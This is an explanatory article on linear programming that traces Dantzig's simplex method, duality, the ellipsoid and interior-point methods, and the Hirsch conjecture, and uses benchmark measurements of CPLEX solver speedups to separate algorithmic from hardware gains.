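# Dantzig's simplex method and the speedup of linear programming solvers as a measure of algorithmic progress

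## What is linear programming, and how does Dantzig's simplex method solve it?

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits on the plan are linear, meaning that each quantity contributes in proportion to its size. The American mathematician George Dantzig (1914–2005) formulated the general problem in 1947 while working for the US Air Force, and devised the simplex method to solve it the same year. Oil companies were the first large commercial users, followed by airlines and manufacturers. Progress in the field is unusually well recorded because old versions of the software still run on new computers, so researchers can measure how much of the gain in speed came from better algorithms and how much from better machines. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence have drawn on those measurements.

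*Concepts, Origins, and Use of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1957) illustrates proportionality with an oil refinery, where distilling twice as many barrels of crude a day takes twice the heating capacity, costs twice as much and yields twice as much fuel oil, diesel and gasoline. Real processes are seldom exactly proportional, but many come close enough for planning.

### The problem and its corners

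A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of several variables, the objective, under linear equations or inequalities, the constraints. A small one will serve for the rest of the explanation:

Maximise 3x + 5y, subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12, 3x + 2y ≤ 18, with x and y not negative.

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y batches of another, with profits of 3 and 5 per batch. The three constraints limit the hours on three machines to 4, 12 and 18, respectively. The points (x, y) that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region, which here is a five-sided polygon with corners, or vertices, at (0,0), (4,0), (4,3), (2,6) and (0,6).

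To find a best plan, it is enough to check these five points. All plans with a profit of 15 lie on the line 3x + 5y = 15, and plans with higher profits lie on parallel lines further from the origin. As the profit increases, the line slides outwards until it is about to leave the region. It last touches the region at a single vertex or along a whole edge, which has a vertex at each end. The argument fails if the constraints contradict each other, so that no plan exists, or if the region extends without limit in the direction of higher profit, so that the line never leaves it. Dantzig (1956), in *The Central Mathematical Problem*, used the same sliding line and stated the algebraic counterpart: if an LP with m equations in non-negative variables has a best solution, it has one in which at most m variables are positive.

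This makes the search finite, but there can still be far too many vertices to check. Dantzig liked to illustrate this with the assignment of 70 men to 70 jobs, an LP whose vertices are exactly the possible assignments. There are 70! of them, more than 10 to the power 100. Dantzig (1981) wrote in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that an Earth full of computers, each checking a billion assignments a second since the big bang, would still not have finished. Standard simplex software on an IBM mainframe of the 1970s solved the problem in about a second.

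### Planning for the Air Force

The "programming" in linear programming originally meant planning, not writing computer code. In the American military, a program was a schedule for training, supplying and deploying units. Dantzig spent the Second World War at the headquarters of the Army Air Forces, where he ran the Combat Analysis Branch and became an expert at preparing these schedules with desk calculators. By his account, one round of wartime programming took about seven months even with the most careful scheduling. In 1946, when he had finished his doctorate and was looking for a university post, his Pentagon colleagues tried to keep him by challenging him to mechanise the process.

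Dantzig started from the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which tabulated how much each American industry bought from every other. Leontief's model had one production process for each product and did not change over time, but the Air Force needed a schedule and alternatives to choose between. To make such choices, planners had only ground rules handed down by senior officers. In *Profile of George Dantzig*, Dantzig gave the interviewer Lustig a typical example: "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." By mid-1947 Dantzig had replaced the rules with a single linear objective. He considered this new in itself, since planners who could not compute a best plan had had little reason to define one.

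In June 1947, Dantzig visited the economist Tjalling Koopmans in Chicago to ask how economists solved such systems. They had no method, so he looked for one himself and proposed the simplex method that summer. A year later, Koopmans suggested shortening Dantzig's phrase "programming in a linear structure" to "linear programming", which became the name of the field.

Others had described parts of linear programming and the simplex method before Dantzig. Joseph Fourier in the 1820s and Charles de la Vallée Poussin in 1911 described moving along the edges of a feasible region. Dantzig, in *Linear Programming*, compared their influence to that of an electronic computer found in an Egyptian tomb. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a study of linear programming in 1939, after engineers from a plywood trust consulted him about using their machines efficiently. Frank Hitchcock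 studied the cheapest way to ship goods from several sources to many destinations in 1941, and Koopmans wrote on the same problem in 1942 in a paper that remained classified. Cottle, Johnson and Wets conclude in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)* that Dantzig worked independently of all of them. The dispute over priority matters little for the history of computation. Bixby (2012) observes in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that Dantzig, unlike the economists of his time, treated an LP as something to compute actual answers from.

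### The method, step by step

The simplex method starts at one vertex and moves along an edge to a better one. It repeats this step until no edge leads to a better vertex. The computer does this with algebra and doesn't need a picture.

The simplex method first turns each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures how much of the limit is unused. The workshop's three slack variables are s₁ = 4 − x, s₂ = 12 − 2y and s₃ = 18 − 3x − 2y, and none may be negative. There are now three equations in five variables. Setting any two variables to zero generally determines the other three, which are called the basis. If none of those three is negative, the point is a vertex.

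The easiest starting basis consists of the slacks themselves. With x = y = 0 they equal 4, 12 and 18, the workshop stands idle, and the profit z is 0. (When the origin violates some constraint, a preliminary run of the same method finds a starting vertex.)

The next step is to choose a variable to enter the basis. Since z = 3x + 5y, raising either x or y from zero would increase z. Dantzig's rule is to choose the one with the larger coefficient, here y.

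The first constraint does not involve y, the second limits it to 12/2 = 6, and the third limits it to 18/2 = 9. The ratio test selects the smallest of these ratios. If no constraint limited y, the profit would have no upper limit, and the method would report this. Here, the slack s₂ reaches zero at y = 6, so y replaces s₂ in the basis. This exchange is called a pivot. To carry it out, the method solves the second equation for y and substitutes the result everywhere else.

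The profit is now z = 30 + 3x − (5/2)s₂. Only x has a positive coefficient, so x enters. The first constraint limits x to 4, and the third, after the substitution, limits it to 6/3 = 2. So s₃ leaves, and a second pivot gives z = 36 − (3/2)s₂ − s₃. Both coefficients are now negative, so raising s₂ or s₃ above zero would lower the profit, and the method stops.

| Vertex (x, y) | Equations for the basis | Profit z |
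|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | s₁ = 4 − x; s₂ = 12 − 2y; s₃ = 18 − 3x − 2y | 3x + 5y |
| (0, 6) | s₁ = 4 − x; y = 6 − s₂/2; s₃ = 6 − 3x + s₂ | 30 + 3x − (5/2)s₂ |
| (2, 6) | s₁ = 2 − s₂/3 + s₃/3; y = 6 − s₂/2; x = 2 + s₂/3 − s₃/3 | 36 − (3/2)s₂ − s₃ |

The choice of entering variable affects the number of pivots. If x had entered first, the path would have run through (4,0) and (4,3) and taken three pivots instead of two.

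If every pivot raises the objective, no basis can recur, so the method must end because there are finitely many bases. But a tie in the ratio test leaves a basic variable at zero. The next pivot may then leave the objective unchanged, and in principle the method can repeat the same bases forever. Dantzig at first assumed there would be no such ties, because four planes in space hardly ever meet at one point. But every practical problem that his Air Force branch tested turned out to have them. In the early 1950s, he and several colleagues worked out tie-breaking rules that guarantee the method ends.

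Dantzig at first rejected this walk along the edges because it seemed bound to be inefficient, as he recalls in *Origins of the Simplex Method* (Dantzig, 1987). He changed his mind because of another picture, from his doctoral thesis, in which each variable is a point whose position records its coefficients in the constraints and whose height is its cost. In the version he first studied, where the variables add up to one, a plan is a set of weights on these points, and their centre of gravity must fall on a fixed vertical line. The cheapest plan has the lowest centre of gravity. A basis of m points spans a simplex, which is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The algorithm finds the point furthest below the plane of that simplex and swaps it into the basis. Few points lie on the underside of the whole cloud, so Dantzig guessed that the method would have few choices to make and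 would finish in about m steps. He noticed only afterwards that this method was the edge walk he had rejected.

His guess was good. Cottle and colleagues report the field's rule of thumb that the method takes roughly 3m/2 steps in practice, although specially constructed problems can force it through an exponential number of vertices.

### Prices, and a proof that 36 is the best value

The last line of the table contains more than a stopping signal. The coefficients of the slacks, with their signs reversed, are prices on the three limits: 0 for the first, 3/2 for the second and 1 for the third. Multiply each constraint by its price and add. The second becomes 3y ≤ 18, the third stays 3x + 2y ≤ 18, and together they give

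3x + 5y ≤ 36.

Every feasible plan satisfies this inequality, so no plan can earn more than 36, and (2,6) earns exactly that. Anyone can check the answer in a minute without trusting the algorithm or knowing how it works.

Each price is also the amount that one more hour on that machine would add to the best profit. This is 3/2 for the second machine and 1 for the third. It is zero for the first, because the best plan leaves two of its four hours idle.

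Finding the right prices is itself an LP, the dual of the original. Suppose an outsider wants to rent all the machine time at hourly prices u, v and w, for the smallest possible total bill, 4u + 12v + 18w. The workshop will agree only if the rent for the time that goes into each batch is at least the profit on that batch, so u + 3w ≥ 3 and 2v + 2w ≥ 5, and no price can be negative. The bill at any prices that meet these conditions is a ceiling on the workshop's profit, by the same multiplication and addition as above. By the duality theorem, the lowest ceiling equals the highest profit whenever a best plan exists.

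Dantzig first heard of duality on 3 October 1947, when he described his problem to the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton, who responded with an impromptu lecture of an hour and a half. Von Neumann had published a book on game theory with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and he conjectured that linear programming and game theory were equivalent. Dantzig wrote up a proof for his Pentagon office the following January but never published it, because he considered the result von Neumann's.

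### Whole numbers

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Solving the LP without this requirement and rounding the answer may break a constraint or miss the best plan. The standard method, branch-and-bound, also starts by solving the LP without the requirement. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 2.4, the method splits the problem into two LPs, one with that variable at most 2 and the other with it at least 3. It keeps splitting in this way and discards any LP whose value is no better than that of the best whole-number plan found so far. One MIP can therefore require solving thousands of LPs, which is a large part of why the speed of LP software matters.

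### The first computations

The first serious test of the simplex method was a diet problem that the economist George Stigler had already tried to solve. Stigler had looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that would give a man enough of nine nutrients. By judiciously substituting one food for another, he had found a diet that cost $39.93 a year. In the fall of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards applied the simplex method to the problem. According to the University of Cambridge's *History of the Diet Problem*, nine clerks with desk calculators spent 120 man-days on it and found the true minimum, $39.69.

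This calculation almost certainly had nine constraints, not the 21 that Bixby gives in his 2012 history. Bixby refers there to Dantzig's 1963 textbook, but the passage from it that Dantzig quoted to Lustig has "nine equations in seventy-seven unknowns". Nine is also the number of nutrients, and the figure given in Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*.

The simplex method then moved to electronic computers, partly funded by the Air Force. INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), which prints the recollections of two members of Dantzig's group, dates the first run to 1951, when the Bureau's SEAC computer took 18 hours to solve a deployment model with 48 equations and 71 variables. The solution took 73 pivots, about 15 minutes each, according to Bixby's *Linear Programming* (2022). Around 1952, a group at the Bureau also compared the simplex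 method with rival procedures from von Neumann and the mathematician Theodore Motzkin on a set of test problems, and the simplex method clearly won.

In 1952 Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where he worked with the programmer William Orchard-Hays. Their first machine was a card-programmed calculator, an assembly of tabulating equipment that they controlled by wiring patch-boards. Each pivot requires solving equations whose coefficients are the columns of the current basis, and the first RAND version recomputed the full inverse of that matrix every time. Dantzig was appalled by the result. He then remembered that his colleague Alex Orden had suggested storing the inverse as a product of very simple matrices and adding one more factor at each pivot. With this "product form", the same calculator solved a version of the diet problem with 26 constraints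 and 71 variables in 1953. It took about 8 hours, much of it spent feeding in cards by hand. Bixby gives no timing for the earlier version, so the size of the gain is unknown, but it came entirely from the algorithm because the hardware was unchanged.

Codes for IBM's new scientific computers followed quickly. Bixby dates the IBM 701 version, which could handle 101 constraints, to 1954–55. He dates the IBM 704 version to 1955–56; it could handle 255 constraints and seems to have been the first that outside users received. An improved version reached 512 constraints by about 1959, when the oil industry was making significant use of LP. Cottle and colleagues report that a 701 solved the diet problem in twelve minutes, though they place this in 1953, before Bixby's date for the code. That is nearly 5,000 times faster than the 120 eight-hour man-days the problem had taken by hand. This speedup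 is weak evidence of algorithmic progress, since it compares clerks with a computer and the method had also changed in between.

The Air Force planning problem that had prompted this work was still far too large to solve. In 1951 the Air Force had over a million people in some ten thousand units, and used about a million kinds of supplies. Dantzig's group had recognised early on that no foreseeable computer could prepare detailed programs on that scale by linear programming. From 1948 it therefore built "triangular" models for the detailed work, in which each quantity follows from the ones before it, so there is nothing left to optimise.

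## What did the ellipsoid and interior-point methods add, and why did the simplex method survive?

The rule of thumb that the simplex method takes about 3m/2 steps describes the problems that people actually solve. It is not a guarantee. In 1972, the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty squashed a d-dimensional cube, which has 2ᵈ vertices, in such a way that Dantzig's rule for choosing the entering variable takes the method through all of them. A well-known version with three variables is:

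Maximise 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, subject to x₁ ≤ 1, 20x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, 200x₁ + 20x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10,000, with no variable negative.

The best plan sets x₃ to 10,000 and the rest to zero. A single pivot from the origin would reach it if x₃ entered first. But x₃ has the smallest coefficient, so Dantzig's rule picks x₁, and the method takes seven pivots and visits all eight vertices, with objective values of 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ vertices, and visiting them all at a million pivots a second would take 36 years.

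Kukharenko (2025) writes that every known version of the simplex method takes an exponentially long path on some problems. For some randomised rules, the proven growth is slightly slower than exponential but still faster than any polynomial. After Klee and Minty, it was an open question whether any method could solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, counting the digits of its numbers.

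### The ellipsoid method

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan settled the question in 1979, using a method that others had developed for more general problems. The method only decides whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, and finds one if so, but duality makes this enough to solve a linear program. For the workshop, the inequalities are the constraints on the plan (x, y), the constraints on the prices (u, v, w), and 3x + 5y ≥ 4u + 12v + 18w. Profit can never exceed the rental bill when the first two sets of constraints hold, so in any solution the two are equal and the plan is optimal.

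The ellipsoid method starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and tests the ball's centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts the ball through the centre, parallel to that constraint's boundary, and discards the half that cannot contain a solution. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half and tests the new centre.

With d unknowns, each new ellipsoid has less than e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the last, so the volume shrinks by at least a factor of e every 2(d+1) steps. Let L be the number of bits needed to write the problem down. The coordinates of a vertex are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most about L bits, which limits how large the first ball must be. Once the constraints are loosened very slightly, the same fact limits how small a nonempty set of solutions can be. The logarithm of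 the ratio between these two volumes grows no faster than dL, so the method needs O(d²L) steps. If it has found no solution by then, none exists.

Bixby notes that the theorem was not a surprise. An optimal plan comes with prices that prove it is optimal, and problems with short proofs for both yes and no answers often turn out to have polynomial algorithms. The bigger effect was on combinatorial optimisation. At each step the ellipsoid method needs only one violated constraint, so it can handle problems with far too many constraints to list, as long as there is a quick way to find a violated one.

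People soon gave up the ellipsoid method for ordinary LP computation because each cut removes so little in high dimensions. A step leaves 77% of the search area with two unknowns, but 99.5% of the volume with 100. Narrowing the search by a factor of a million in each of 100 directions takes about 276,000 steps, while the simplex method needs perhaps 150 pivots on a problem with 100 constraints. The ellipsoid method also runs close to its worst case on easy problems, because the cut always goes through the centre. Khachiyan's result showed that a polynomial guarantee does not ensure a fast program.

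### Karmarkar's method and the central path

In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T's Bell Laboratories published a method that had a polynomial guarantee and also worked in practice. It moves through the inside of the feasible region. A step towards higher profit from a point next to a wall soon hits the wall, so before each step the method applies a projective transformation, a change of perspective that moves the current point to the centre of the region. It then takes the step and transforms back. Karmarkar proved a bound of O(nL) steps, where n is the number of inequalities, including those that keep variables non-negative (the workshop has five).

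Researchers quickly connected this to older work by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick on logarithmic barriers, and the methods that solvers use today grew out of that connection. A barrier method adds a penalty for coming near a wall. In the workshop, the new objective is

3x + 5y + μ(log x + log y + log s₁ + log s₂ + log s₃),

where μ is a positive number. The logarithm plunges as its variable approaches zero, so the best point for any given μ lies strictly inside the region. When μ is large, the point sits well away from all the walls. As μ shrinks towards zero, the point traces a curve, the central path, that ends at a best plan.

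A little calculus gives the conditions for being on the path. Recall that the rental prices u, v and w had to satisfy u + 3w ≥ 3 and 2v + 2w ≥ 5. The amounts by which they exceed these limits are the dual slacks of x and y, while the prices themselves are the dual slacks of s₁, s₂ and s₃. On the central path, each variable times its dual slack equals μ:

x(u + 3w − 3) = y(2v + 2w − 5) = s₁u = s₂v = s₃w = μ.

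Adding up the five products gives exactly the difference between the rental bill and the profit, so that difference is 5μ. This tells the solver at every point how far it can still be from the best value:

| μ | Plan (x, y) | Profit | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.59, 3.68) | 23.17 | 73.17 |
| 1 | (1.89, 5.68) | 34.06 | 39.06 |
| 0.1 | (1.99, 5.97) | 35.80 | 36.30 |
| limit 0 | (2, 6) | 36 | 36 |

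To follow the path, a primal-dual barrier method keeps a plan and a set of prices together. It lowers μ slightly and corrects both with a step of Newton's method. All the conditions are linear except the products. If a variable x has the dual slack t, and the two are about to change by Δx and Δt, the Newton step replaces the condition on their product by

xt + xΔt + tΔx = μ,

leaving out the tiny term ΔxΔt. What remains is one system of linear equations, which the computer solves to get all the changes at once. The approximation is good as long as μ falls by no more than a fraction of about 1/√n per step. At that rate the gap halves every O(√n) steps, and on the order of L halvings are enough, which gives O(√n L) steps in total. *ArcLP* (2026) describes this as the best bound among interior-point algorithms. Commercial codes reduce μ much more aggressively than the proof allows, and usually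 finish within a few dozen steps even on very large problems. Each of those steps is far more work than a pivot.

### KORBX and the revival of the simplex method

AT&T tried to sell Karmarkar's discovery as a system named KORBX, without much success. According to Bixby, KORBX failed because competing codes caught up with it. Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno wrote OB1, a primal-dual barrier code that became generally available around 1991, and simplex codes such as CPLEX and IBM's OSL improved sharply in the same years. OB1 was the leading barrier code of its day, but it also failed commercially.

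The improvement in simplex codes surprised people in the field. In the early 1980s, they generally felt that LP software had matured and that, after almost 40 years of work, the simplex method had little room for improvement. Bixby credits Karmarkar with reviving interest in the method, and considers that revival partly responsible for early developments in CPLEX, first released in 1988. Bixby wrote CPLEX's original code, so his account is first-hand, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened without Karmarkar.

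Several of the gains came from ideas that were already years old. Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex method in 1954, but until about 1990 solvers used it almost only inside branch-and-bound. It then became a general-purpose method, and developers combined it with steepest-edge pricing, which judges a move by the improvement per unit of distance travelled, so that a variable is no longer chosen merely because of its units. Developers also made much better use of sparsity, since most coefficients in a large LP are zero.

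Bixby wrote in 2012 that barrier methods were increasingly often the fastest on large LPs solved from scratch, because many processor cores can share the work of a barrier step, while attempts to spread the simplex method over several cores had essentially failed. But commercial barrier codes still finish with a simplex computation. A barrier method stops slightly inside the feasible region, and if many plans are equally good, it approaches the middle of that set. A step called crossover then turns its answer into a vertex with a basis and cleans up numerical errors. Crossover's pivots must run one after another, so it takes a growing share of the total time as parallel machines speed up the barrier part.

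### What a basis is good for

Users want a basis mainly for solving problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bixby says the vast majority of LPs solved from scratch in practice are the first step in solving a mixed-integer program. Branch-and-bound then solves many more LPs, each of which differs from one already solved by a single new limit on a variable. Starting from the earlier LP's basis, the solver needs very little computation to solve the new one.

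Suppose the workshop has its best plan (2, 6) and branch-and-bound now adds the limit x ≤ 1. The last line of the table in the previous section gave x = 2 + s₂/3 − s₃/3 and a profit of 36 − (3/2)s₂ − s₃. The new limit has the slack

s₄ = 1 − x = −1 − s₂/3 + s₃/3,

which is negative at the old vertex, so the old plan is no longer allowed. But the profit line still has no positive coefficients, which means that the old prices remain valid. The dual simplex method works from exactly this position. It takes the negative variable s₄ out of the basis and brings in s₃, the only variable whose increase would repair it. The profit becomes 33 − (5/2)s₂ − 3s₄, and the method is done after one pivot, at the plan (1, 6).

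A barrier method has no comparable shortcut. Its last point lies very close to several boundaries of the feasible region, and the new limit usually excludes that point. To make good progress, the method needs a point well inside the new region, so it has to repeat most of the work. Bixby calls barrier methods generally impractical within the search tree.

### Why typical runs are short

The simplex method rarely behaves as it does on Klee and Minty's cubes. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts says of its performance on real problems, "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast." Explaining this speed took a different kind of mathematics.

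Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001. They took the worst possible LP and added a little random noise to every coefficient. They proved that, for one particular pivot rule, the simplex method's expected running time is then polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. The bad examples depend on exact coefficients, so a small random error destroys them.

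Their first bound, which included d^55, n^86 and σ^(−30), was far too large to explain actual running times. Later work reduced the exponents, and in 2025 Eleon Bach and Huiberts proved a bound on the number of pivots of roughly d^(11/4) σ^(−1/2), times a power of log n. They also showed that no simplex method can substantially improve the dependence on the noise.

The model is still unsatisfying because it adds noise to every coefficient. Most coefficients in a real LP are exactly zero, and those zeros reflect facts about the problem, such as that a refinery in Texas uses no crude from a tank in Ohio. The noise removes that structure, so the theorem covers problems that don't look like the ones people solve.

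A more recent result concerns the perturbations that solvers themselves add. Simplex codes perturb a problem, for example by moving each constraint's limit by a tiny random amount, to avoid the ties that Dantzig's Air Force branch kept running into. They remove the perturbation near the end. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she and her colleagues have shown that simplex methods with perturbed limits run in polynomial time. Changing only the limits leaves the zero coefficients in the constraints at zero. This result seems to explain the method's record better than smoothed analysis does, because real codes perturb problems in this way.

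### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Klee and Minty's cube has a short path that Dantzig's rule misses, so a cleverer rule might still always find a short path, provided there always is one. Warren Hirsch raised this question in 1957. In the version from Dantzig's textbook, quoted by Ziegler (2012), the question is whether one can always get from any vertex to any other in at most m pivots, where m is the number of equations. The geometric version concerns the diameter of a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides), which is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two vertices that are furthest apart. The conjecture was that the diameter is at most n − d, where n is the number of flat sides, or facets, and d is the dimension.

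Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010. According to *Hirsch conjecture*, his example has 43 dimensions and 86 inequalities, and two of its vertices are at least 44 steps apart, one more than the conjecture allowed. The best later examples exceeded Hirsch's bound by about 5%, too little to rule out a polynomial algorithm, so researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some fixed polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter. Opinion was divided, and according to Huiberts most people would not have bet either way.

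OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026, found by an internal AI model and checked in the proof language Lean. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture. The new proof constructs polytopes whose diameter eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. It also shows more than the disproof needed, because the number of steps is still more than polynomial even if a single step may jump between any two vertices on the same low-dimensional face, and the dimension of that face may grow slowly with n.

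This excludes a polynomial simplex method of the textbook kind, whatever its pivot rule. Any vertex can be made the only best plan by a suitable choice of objective, so the method can be made to start and finish at the two vertices of such a polytope that are farthest apart along its edges. Even the shortest path between them has more than polynomially many edges, and each pivot moves along at most one edge, so the method must make more than polynomially many pivots.

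Huiberts sees little practical effect, and her reasons are convincing. The smallest polytope in the construction has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a figure she got from an AI model. More importantly, the theorem applies to a method that visits only exact vertices, while real codes, which she describes as full of "dark floating-point magic", work with rounded numbers and perturbed limits. Her own group had proved that simplex methods with perturbed limits are polynomial, so the disproof means that perturbation, which programmers adopted as a practical trick, now provably speeds up the simplex method.

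Short routes do exist for walks that may leave the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026) allows steps through the inside of the region, in any direction an edge could take if the constraints were shifted. With m constraints, O(m² log m) such steps are enough to connect any two vertices. The paper's method for computing the route requires the destination as an input, so it does not solve an LP by itself.

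### A strongly polynomial algorithm

OpenAI's other LP result of the same day concerns the L in the bounds above. Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's methods are only weakly polynomial because their bounds on the number of steps also grow with the number of digits in the coefficients. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on its arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists for linear programming was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of unsolved problems for the 21st century.

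Before November, researchers had strongly polynomial algorithms only for special classes of LPs. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) covered LPs with at most two non-zero coefficients in each row, or at most two in each column. Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues had also shown a limitation of interior-point methods. They built LPs, a counterpart to Klee and Minty's cubes, whose central path bends so much that following it closely takes an exponential number of straight segments. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), from October, dealt with classes of LPs for which the number of segments stays small.

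OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and works for all LPs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the key claims of the paper presenting it are formalised in Lean. The algorithm can't simply walk along edges from vertex to vertex, since the earlier Hirsch disproof excludes that, or only follow a standard barrier's central path, which Allamigeon and colleagues had already excluded.

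A strongly polynomial bound does not necessarily make an algorithm faster in practice, although Faisal presents this one as a faster way to solve LPs. Solvers mostly work with numbers of a fixed length, so they gain little from a bound that doesn't depend on the number of digits. The bound can also still involve a high power of the problem's size. Khachiyan's theorem was also a landmark, but nobody uses his ellipsoid method for practical problems such as scheduling a refinery.

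## How much faster did linear programming solvers become, and how much of that came from algorithms?

Developers measure how fast a solver runs on real problems because they can't determine this from theorems. They run an old and a new version on the same computer and the same set of models, then divide the old running time by the new one for each model. Because the computer is the same, the ratio measures the speedup from better algorithms and programming.

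The speedup ratios are averaged using the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n ratios. Suppose a new version solves one model ten times faster and another ten times slower. The ordinary average of 10 and 1/10 is about 5, which looks like a big improvement, while the geometric mean is 1. Geometric means can also be multiplied across successive releases. If each of two releases is three times faster than the one before on the same models, the total speedup is a factor of nine.

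### CPLEX from 1988 to 2004

The best-known measurements are Bixby's tests of CPLEX. Lustig's *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming* describes the procedure as of 2003. The largest test used 680 real LPs with up to 7 million constraints and a time limit of four days each. No single test could span more than ten years, so the overall speedup figure combines results from several tests.

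For 1988 to 2004, Bixby reports a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines. Together they make 5.28 million, enough to turn a two-month computation into one of about a second. (His 2012 history prints the product as "3300 · 2000", but the total it gives is 3,300 times 1,600.)

According to Bixby's 2022 slides, the factor of 3,300 compares the primal simplex method alone at the start with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier at the end, chosen separately for each model after running all three. Bixby concedes that one can argue about this. The choice matters because the three methods' running times can differ enormously on a single model. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, list an LP that primal simplex solved in 31 seconds and dual simplex in 163 seconds, while barrier had not finished after 10,069 seconds.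 On another LP, it was dual simplex that did not finish. Users can get close to the best-of-three time by running all the methods at once on separate cores, but this takes more hardware.

The machine factor is also an average of very different numbers. In Lustig's 2003 figures, faster machines had sped up simplex algorithms by a factor of 800 and barrier algorithms by a factor of 13,000, while better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2,360. Hardware had therefore contributed more than algorithms for users of barrier codes, but less for users of simplex.

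Model size makes an even bigger difference. Lustig gives times for a family of military airlift models that grow as they cover more time periods:

| Time periods | Constraints | 1988 version | 1997 version | 2002 version | Speedup, 1988–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,953 | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 4 |
| 10 | 16,558 | 209 s | 13 s | 2.6 s | 80 |
| 30 | 49,944 | 15,892 s | 1,155 s | 39 s | 406 |
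| 70 | 114,944 | 335,292 s | 21,120 s | 198 s | 1,695 |

The old version's running time grew roughly quadratically with the number of periods, and the new version's grew roughly linearly. A tester could therefore get almost any speedup between 4 and 1,700 by choosing the size of the model. Average speedups also depend on model size. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) recount in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that Bixby found a geometric mean speedup of 2.3 across 677 models for 1997–2001, but over 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints.

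### The model that would have taken 82 years

The most famous example is a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002, Bixby ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on it using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

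People often restate this result as a claim that the model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988. That figure is an extrapolation, evidently made by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, a round number for the gain in processor speed, which gives 81.6 years. Lustig's factor of 800 for simplex would give 65 years, and Bixby's 1,600 would give 131. A desktop computer of 1988 almost certainly could not have loaded the model at all. Koch and colleagues note that Bixby's test machine in 1999 had 512 megabytes of memory, and that the largest LP it could handle had about as many variables as this model.

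The 43,500-fold speedup was measured on a very large model, the kind that gained most, and is 13 times the average for the period.

### Where the gain came from

An airline's fleet-assignment problem shows how much the choice of method could matter. It had only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, yet in 1987 CPLEX 1.0 ran on a Cray supercomputer for seven hours without even finding a starting vertex. Bixby and his colleagues first added better handling of ties, which made the problem solvable but still slow. A colleague at Cray then solved it in 1,200 seconds with the barrier code OB1 and recommended giving up on the simplex method. Bixby tried the dual simplex method instead, and later added steepest-edge pricing. He gives these times for CPLEX 3.0, all on one workstation:

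| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex, examining only some candidate variables at each pivot | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex with Dantzig's rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex with steepest-edge pricing | 273 |

Moving to the dual simplex method saved a factor of 11 here, and replacing Dantzig's rule saved another 9.

Few models gained this much from a change of method. In Lustig's figures, the dual simplex method was on average only twice as fast as the primal, and the best of the three methods was 7.5 times faster than the primal. Dividing the overall speedup of 2,360 by 7.5 leaves a factor of roughly 300 that the primal simplex method gained by itself, so most of the gain seems to have come from implementing an old method better. The production-planning model fits this, since Bixby's 2015 slides give "Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" as its algorithm.

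Much of that work was in linear algebra. In the 1970s, LU factorisation replaced the product form of the inverse, which had rescued the RAND code in 1953. LU factorisation writes the matrix of the current basis as a product of two triangular matrices. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these factors have fewer non-zero entries than the inverse and are numerically more stable. Developers then improved their codes to exploit zeros more fully. If a model has 100,000 constraints but a pivot changes only 50 basic variables, a good routine identifies those 50 and does no arithmetic on the rest. This probably explains much of why big models gained so much more than small ones.

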